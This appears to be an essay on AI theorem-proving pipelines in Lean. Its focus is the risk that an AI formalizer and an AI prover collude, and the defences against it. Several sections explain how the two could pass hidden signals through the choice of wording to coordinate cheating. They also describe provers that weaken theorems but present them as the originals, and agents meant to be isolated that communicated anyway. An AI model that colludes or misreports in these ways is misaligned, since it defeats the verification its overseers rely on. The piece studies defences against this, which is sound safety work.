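| OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code | OpenAI, using AI | Varies | Not yet systematic |

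The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help and published the proof in November 2026. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, except the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines, but the statement it proves was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Whoever added it wrote in the Mathlib change log that it was "just for fun". David Loeffler first announced the statement, and he and Michael Stoll describe the work behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

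That history gives better protection than any test of the formalizer could. People wrote the statement well over a year before the proof existed, with no particular prover in mind, so nobody could have fitted it to what Claude could prove. A colluding system would have had to find a flaw already in the statement.

Someone still had to check that the 17 million lines proved that statement and not a similar one. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the statement in that file. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build with the official copies, byte for byte. This check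 matters because changing a definition can change what a statement means without changing its wording.

Claude was involved on both sides of these checks. Sutherland ran his with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Claude wrote con-leche, one of the two matching tools. But the other matching tool gave the same result, kernels by other developers accepted the proof, and dozens of people compiled the code and got identical output. A model has little opportunity to favour its own family's work in such mechanical checks, because anyone can repeat them with other software.

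The release also proves the generalized hypothesis, which covers a larger class of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and for this it supplies its own statements. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the proof's 175,187 files, shows that two of those files contain the whole claim. A reader has to understand only about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines clause by clause. The statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. It would be false if it also covered zeros with real part 0, because some of these functions have them. The statement can be this short because it uses definitions that people had already built and checked in Mathlib.

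The meaning of even a twenty-line statement can shift slightly if the Mathlib definitions it relies on change. A shorter version of the proof uses the same statement file with a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones weren't, and he hadn't formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. Axiom's final theorem is short, but the file containing it imports over 250,000 lines from the AI-written library Tau Ceti, including about 5,600 lines of definitions. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification, so Axiom couldn't use a statement that people had already checked. When AI writes both the definitions and the proof, whether the two systems are related matters as much as ever, and a person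 can change that only by reading the definitions.

OpenAI's October release shows a simpler way for readers to be misled. It contained 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard writes on Xena that for around 38 of those 290 (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a 1960 conjecture in commutative algebra, but its Lean code proves a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. The kernel checked the code correctly in these cases, but readers who assume that Lean has checked the main result whenever a paper "comes with Lean code" will sometimes be wrong.

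### The Navier-Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that a Lean proof came with it. OpenAI said that this resolved the Millennium Prize problem by establishing cases C and D of the official formulation. De Domenico (2026) objected to the announcement in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* because outside experts hadn't yet scrutinised the argument.

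Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) made a more specific criticism in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They compared parts of the written proof with the Lean proof and found mismatches. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it is weaker. For another bound, the Lean proof establishes a different inequality by a different method.

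They also give a small example of this. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the user's argument was wrong. A system that stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof has a strong incentive to repair a bad argument instead of translating it.

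This dispute is about whether the *proof* was translated faithfully, not whether the *statement* was. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. A user who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up needs a faithful statement and a valid proof of it, but that proof doesn't have to follow the paper's.

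The distinction is less clear when somebody wants to reuse an intermediate result. If another mathematician cites the four-derivative lemma as "checked in Lean", they are relying on a misformalization, because Lean checked only the five-derivative version. The four-derivative version is stronger and may well be true. But every lemma that people want to reuse needs its own statement checked, and a long paper can contain hundreds of them.

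Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, about the two mismatches in OpenAI's formalization, and it found each in a little over three minutes. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried that models protect work by related models. However, the researchers had told it where to look and what they suspected, so the exchange doesn't show whether it would have raised the problem unprompted.

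### People make mistakes too

People often misformalize, at least when they write statements in bulk. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (32%) in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. Ospanov and colleagues found that the Lean and the English didn't match for more than half of miniF2F's 488 problems, and they corrected over 300 of the Lean statements to remove errors and simplifications. AI auditors found mistakes in 11 of the 50 hand-written and reviewed statements from the *Annals of Mathematics*.

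Even the statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed a correction. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version returns an arbitrary number there, about −0.977. Loeffler's first statement did not exclude 1, an omission that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false, since 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part. Because the value is not 0, the two versions are provably equivalent in Lean.

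Reviewers miss errors for similar reasons. In one translation in *Beyond Compilation*, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The statement sounds right but is false because Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. In a random sample of translations, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of cases.

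Some of this disagreement is about what counts as faithful. *Fyan* (2026) describes an automatic audit that rejected a statement for leaving out the condition that a space has finite dimension. Human experts had accepted it because the source textbook assumes finite dimension throughout. Mathematicians normally read this way, but a prover works only with what the statement contains. For *M2F* (2026), a human expert checked the AI-written statements used as proof targets for several textbooks and didn't need to edit any. The translations may have been good or the expert lenient, and it's hard to tell which without a second audit.

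At an error rate of about 30%, as in ProofNet, a person would let through 3% false answers under the original assumptions, and would be safer than the strong formalizer only if the chance of collusion exceeded about 5%. But benchmarks contain hundreds of statements that few people read closely. If several experts examine one important statement and get the error rate down to 3%, they match the strong formalizer even if it is honest, and are safer if there is any chance of collusion. Human mistakes also have the advantage that nobody chose them to suit the prover. A capable prover may still find and use them, so this advantage is greatest when the prover is honest.

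### Confirming a statement instead of writing it

Careful human work on every statement would be too slow for a system that answers thousands of questions. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by limiting what people have to check. On its platform, a "mission" consists of a main theorem, the definitions behind it and the main steps toward its proof. AI drafts these in Lean, and a person has to confirm each one before the platform publishes it in a form that nobody can change. AI agents can then add intermediate lemmas without review, because a flawed lemma can do harm only if it helps to prove a confirmed statement, and the kernel checks those proofs.

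The person doesn't need to know Lean. A second AI agent translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original text, and the person compares the translation with the original. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that a statement about factorials covered the case n = 0, which someone reading the Lean code might easily overlook.

Having a second agent translate the Lean statement back into natural language makes the human's judgment depend on that agent. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating back doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to establish that the new translation is faithful. A second agent from the formalizer's family might share its misunderstanding, or might describe a theorem it recognised instead of the statement it was given. Withholding the source makes this less likely, but an agent can easily recognise a well-known theorem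 from its Lean code. A second agent from another family would help, and so would a person who can read the Lean statement directly.

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that learning to read statements takes much less time than learning to write proofs. They taught their colleagues with a game in which a language model gave two Lean versions of a theorem, one correct and one with a subtle planted error, and the players had to find the error. A scored version of that game would be an easy and useful experiment. If the model that planted the errors came from the same family as the formalizer, the score would estimate how many deliberate mistakes a trained reader catches, which is the number we most need to compare people with strong formalizers.

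## What information should pass between the two roles?

A developer who keeps an AI formalizer and an AI prover can still limit what passes between them. Copies of a model can sometimes coordinate with no channel at all, so this reduces the risk of collusion without removing it. Every link also does useful work for honest systems:

| Link | Useful work | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the question | The prover can notice a mistranslation | Someone else has to compare the question with the Lean statement |
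| The formalizer's Lean text | It tells the prover what to prove | The system stops working, though a program can standardise the wording |
| The prover's reports of failure | They expose false statements and missing conditions | Mistakes stay in place and questions go unanswered |
| Shared memory and files | Later attempts avoid earlier dead ends | The systems repeat work |
| Shared libraries | Both systems use the same definitions | The prover can't interpret the statement |

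### Should the prover see the question?

Provers that see the question have caught formalization errors. Logical Intelligence ran its Aleph prover on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean, and gave it both the English and the Lean version of each problem. The company reports that Aleph fixed formalization errors in 15 problems during one run and 12 more in a later run.

However, a prover that is allowed to fix a statement can also make it worse. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems in ordinary language, reports that models sometimes weakened a conclusion, restricted the domain or proved only a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. Letting the prover report a mismatch is safer than letting it change the statement.

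Seeing the question can help a dishonest prover too. Under the loose candy statement, the Lean targets for the answers 3 and 6 are `3 ∣ 12` and `6 ∣ 12`. A prover that sees only these can't tell which answer is false. The developer could therefore show the prover the question only after it has submitted its proof. The prover could then still report a mismatch, but it could no longer use the question to choose an answer.

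This requires one more call to the model, and it doesn't suit research mathematics. The proving agents in *Turing Agent*, for example, build their Lean proofs by following a paper's written argument, which reveals the question.

### How much a choice of wording can carry

A Lean statement can convey more than its meaning. The candy problem's `3 * 4 = 12` could equally be `4 * 3 = 12`, `12 = 3 * 4` or `12 = 4 * 3`. If the formalizer can choose freely among these four, and the prover knows what each choice stands for, the choice can carry one of four messages, or two bits. In general, a free choice among N equivalent wordings can carry up to log₂ N bits:

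```
log₂ 4 = 2          log₂ 1,024 = 10
```

Ten independent two-way choices are enough to produce 1,024 wordings, and a long theorem offers many more than ten.

A colluding pair would need very little of this. One yes-or-no signal per question could tell the prover when to cheat. If the pair cheats on one question in 1,000, the signal is almost always "no", so it carries only about 0.011 bits per question on average, or 11 bits over the whole thousand. Yet it would let the two cheat on the same questions, which would happen only about once in a million questions if they chose independently. Reducing ten bits to two is therefore not much protection. (The pair would also need to share a code beforehand, so log₂ N is an upper limit on what they could convey.)

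Putting each statement into a fixed standard form removes most of the formalizer's freedom to signal to the prover through wording. Before the prover sees a statement, an ordinary program can delete comments, rename variables in a set order and standardise the layout. If the program turns all the wordings the formalizer could have chosen into the same text, the prover can learn nothing from which one it chose.

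For some problems, the program can write the entire formal statement. In SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, each problem is to determine whether one numbered law about a binary operation implies another. For example, Law 4, x = x * y, implies Law 3, x = x * x, because y can be x. A program could write the Lean statement from the two law numbers, so an AI would not choose any of the wording.

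Most mathematics is less regular. Two faithful statements can differ in structure or in the definitions they use, and no program can recognise every pair of equivalent statements. *The Faithfulness Gap* checks whether a question and its formal version give the same answers to test questions. This check misses some differences of convention, because every test question gets the same answer under both. The formalizer will therefore still have some choice in how it states a problem, whatever standard form is required.

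Standardising can also hinder honest work. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FormalEvolve*, show that a prover limited to 64 attempts can succeed on one faithful version of a theorem and fail on another. The standard form may be a version the prover fails on.

The prover could still get a convenient wording by rewording the statement itself, as long as it proves in Lean that its version implies the standard one. The formalizer then couldn't use the choice of wording to pass information to the prover. *Turing Agent* applies a similar rule when it splits a theorem into smaller claims. Lean has to confirm that the claims together imply the theorem before any agent works on them.

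### Trying again after a failed proof

The most useful link is probably also the most dangerous. When a proof fails, the system can ask the formalizer for another statement.

Information should sometimes pass between the formalizer and the prover. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents and human experts translated a logic textbook into Lean. One of the book's rules says that if you can prove something about y, you can conclude it about everything, provided that y is arbitrary. Without that condition, you could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. The textbook gives the condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out.

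Earlier checks didn't catch that the rule's definition was missing a condition. Later, an agent kept failing to prove a theorem that relied on the rule, and it couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert had to trace the failure back to the missing condition.

If failed proofs can never lead to a correction, mistakes in the formal statements stay in place. On 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, 97–99% of *Turing Agent*'s statements compiled, depending on the underlying model, but only 57–62% also passed a separate review of their meaning. Locking the statements at that point would have kept an unfaithful statement for about four theorems in ten.

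But asking for new statements until one is proved also favours statements that are easy to prove. With the invented numbers from the training example, 5% of statements are altered in a way that makes them easier, and on a hard question each attempt proves 3% of faithful statements and 90% of altered ones. The system can make up to ten attempts and stops at the first proof.

| How the system uses its ten attempts | It proves a faithful statement | It proves an altered statement |
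|---|---|---|
| All ten on one statement | 25% | 5% |
| One each on ten new statements | 21% | 33% |
| One each on ten new statements, after a judge removes 90% of altered ones | 25% | 4% |

If the formalizer writes a new statement each time, the system is more likely to end up proving an altered statement than a faithful one, even though both AIs are honest. On an easier question, where the prover proves 70% of faithful statements, the chance of ending up with a proof of an altered statement would be only about 6%.

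The judge in the last row solves most of the problem, but only because the calculation treats its misses as random. The table also assumes that the formalizer learns nothing from the failures. If it uses them to write easier statements, altered statements become more common with each round. Feng and colleagues saw this kind of drift when some of their definitions became so loose that later lemmas were trivial to prove.

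The instructions that accompany the feedback also matter. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) prompts a formalizer to treat "prover errors" as hard constraints and to follow the feedback wherever it conflicts with the model's own reading. Those errors seem to be Lean's error messages for code that doesn't compile, and the instruction makes sense for them. If the feedback were about failed proofs, the same instruction would direct the formalizer to give up the question's meaning first.

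Rewards can discourage an agent from altering a theorem to make it easier to prove, though not always enough. *AIProver* trains one agent to write both statements and proofs. A faithful statement with an unfinished proof earns 0.50, while a finished proof of an entirely unfaithful statement earns 0.30. But a statement can also get half credit for faithfulness, and with a finished proof it earns 0.60. An agent stuck on a hard theorem could therefore still gain by altering it slightly.

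#### Narrower ways to report a failure

One option is to limit what the prover can report. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), the prover reports either success or one of four problems: the target is too hard, it isn't provable, something it depends on is missing, or two formalizations conflict. A choice among five codes carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. But the failure codes come with details, which could carry far more. The description of an unprovable target also seems to cover both statements that look false and statements for which the agent found no valid proof, so it doesn't resolve the confusion in the textbook example.

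A proof of a statement's negation lets the kernel confirm that the statement is false, so no one has to trust the prover. Feng and colleagues' pipeline looks for such counter-proofs before it tries to prove the theorems that depend on a definition. After repairing a definition, it also checks that the repair hasn't made the claim stronger than intended. Counter-proofs don't help with loose statements like `6 ∣ 12`, because those statements are true.

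Another option is to stop a failed proof from changing the statement by itself. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for evaluating written proofs, treats a failure only as insufficient evidence and keeps the statement fixed unless a separate check confirms a problem with it. *VALG* (2026) can return work to an earlier stage after a failed proof, but any revision must pass a new independent review or a human check before the system uses it. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) settles the target statements first and reopens human review if anything changes.

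If the pair might collude, the prover's reports should go to a reviewer who compares the statement with the question. The formalizer writes a new statement only if the reviewer finds a mismatch, so a dishonest prover can't keep rejecting faithful statements until it gets one that suits it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) uses a similar intermediary, an orchestrating agent that receives the reason a formalization failed and decides what happens next. The system also strips comments from the Lean code before directly comparing it with the original statement, so a reassuring comment can't influence the result.

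The main drawback is the time review takes. Feng and colleagues' experts spent about six person-months on a single textbook, dealing with more than 600 issues and directly rewriting roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Most systems would need an AI reviewer instead, preferably one unrelated to the formalizer and prover.

### Memory, files and libraries

Provers work better when they have a record of what failed. *Turing Agent* keeps a pool of records about useful lemmas, overlooked conditions and the causes of failed attempts, and gives each proving agent the records relevant to its current claim. Without the pool, these lessons could disappear whenever the system compresses an agent's history.

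A formalizer doesn't need to read any of this. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) keeps its memory of failures within a single proof search. It blocks the prover from retrying a failed proof unchanged and warns it when the search returns to the same dead end. This provides much of the benefit without a link to the formalizer or a record of other questions, from which a prover might learn that earlier shortcuts had succeeded. However, the prover has to rediscover useful lemmas in each search. A developer could reduce this repetition by saving kernel-checked lemmas in standard form and deleting the commentary.

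Developers also need to test whether the separation works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

The two systems do have to share libraries. The definitions a Lean statement uses determine its meaning, and one short lemma in Feng and colleagues' textbook depends on 79 other declarations. Developers can choose a version of the library before the question arrives and prevent both systems from editing it.

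If the formalizer needs a new definition, that definition is part of the statement and needs the same review. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* reports that in early experiments, a single unfaithful definition buried in the code frequently undermined every target statement from a paper.

### What Comparator fixes

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, prevents the prover from changing what it was asked to prove. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, explains how it works. Someone first writes a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. The prover submits a "solution" file with the same theorem and an actual proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, exports the results and checks three things:

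1. The theorem in the solution matches the challenge exactly, including every definition it relies on.
2. The proof uses only axioms on an approved list.
3. Lean's kernel accepts the proof, as does any other kernel the user has chosen.

The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

But Comparator relies on the challenge file and everything it imports to mean what they should, which is why it accepted Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. When an untrusted formalizer writes the challenge, that meaning is in doubt.

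Before Comparator's release, Rute (2025) discussed the tool online with its developer, Henrik Böving, in *FRO's new verifier*. Rute wanted a way to extract a challenge automatically from a long AI-written proof. Böving replied that this looked like "an easy trap for correctness". Rute accepted that the official tool should be strict, but expected that many challenges would contain mistakes and that many proofs would never have had a challenge. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* describes a benchmark that avoids this problem because its authors write each trusted statement once and Comparator does all the scoring.

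Comparator also allows a challenge to leave a definition blank for the prover to fill in. The prover can then fill in a restatement of the problem, which is the same loophole as the answer "the set of x such that x² = 4". The documentation therefore requires an additional check of every such answer, possibly by a person. Giving the prover a fixed list of candidate answers avoids this trick.

None of this limits what the formalizer can convey through its wording, because Comparator accepts any challenge. The program that puts statements into standard form therefore has to run first.

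### Two suspects in separate rooms

Theoretical computer scientists have shown that isolating two dishonest systems from each other can greatly help a verifier check their claims. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) considers a verifier with limited computing power that questions two provers with unlimited computing power. (These "provers" are any systems arguing for a claim, not systems that write Lean proofs.) The provers can plan together and share random numbers beforehand, but once the questioning starts, they cannot exchange messages or see each other's questions.

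Ben-Or and colleagues compare this to questioning two suspects about their alibi in separate rooms. The suspects may have prepared their story for a long time, but they can't prepare for questions they don't expect.

In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that the problems such a verifier can check are exactly those in the class NEXP, which is like NP except that certificates can be exponentially long. The verifier can confirm that a certificate exists even when it is too long for the verifier to read.

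In the simplest form of cross-examination, the verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. The second prover hears only that question, so its answer can't depend on the others, and its answers are in effect a table fixed in advance. If the claim is false, any fixed table will almost certainly fail the verifier's test, so the first prover can pass only by giving at least one answer that differs from the table. With 100 questions, the verifier's random pick will reveal a mismatch at least about 1% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the pair's chance of going undetected is at most about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%.

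This works even if the provers talk between rounds, as long as they can't talk during a round. Babai and colleagues also point out that the timing of messages could convey information, which a schedule fixed in advance prevents.

Even if only the formal statement passes between an AI formalizer and an AI prover, their answers can't be checked against each other, because they answer different questions. The formalizer decides what the original question means, and the prover decides whether the resulting statement has a proof. If the formalizer deliberately writes a wrong statement that can be proved, isolating the prover doesn't expose the mistake, because the prover can prove the statement it was given.

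A second formal statement of the question would restore part of the cross-examination. Another formalizer, or a person, translates the question without seeing the first translation, and the system accepts an answer only if Lean has a proof of both statements. In the candy problem, the first formalizer might write `6 ∣ 12` for the answer 6, while the second writes `6 * 4 = 12`. The second statement has no proof, so the system rejects 6. For the correct answer, 3, both `3 ∣ 12` and `3 * 4 = 12` have proofs, so the system accepts it even though the first statement is too loose.

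Rute suggested doing a version of this for theorems that are easy to state, by writing the statement again independently and then using the original proof to prove the new version. When the two statements mean the same thing, deriving the second from the first is usually much easier than proving it from scratch. If the prover proves 70% of faithful statements, and its successes on two wordings are independent, proving each from scratch would succeed on both only 49% of the time.

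The second statement still gives weaker protection than the theorem. The theorem's verifier asks random questions, whereas both formalizers receive the same question and know what to do with it. Two copies of the same model might plant the same familiar mistake without communicating, so the second formalizer should be as different from the first as possible.

Developers could make the check less predictable by choosing at random which questions get a second statement. If they choose 10% of questions and a second statement always exposes a planted mistake, a pair that cheats ten times has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of escaping detection, and a pair that cheats 30 times has about a 4% chance. But a pair that cheats only once has a 90% chance, so any question where a single false answer could do serious harm should always get a second statement.
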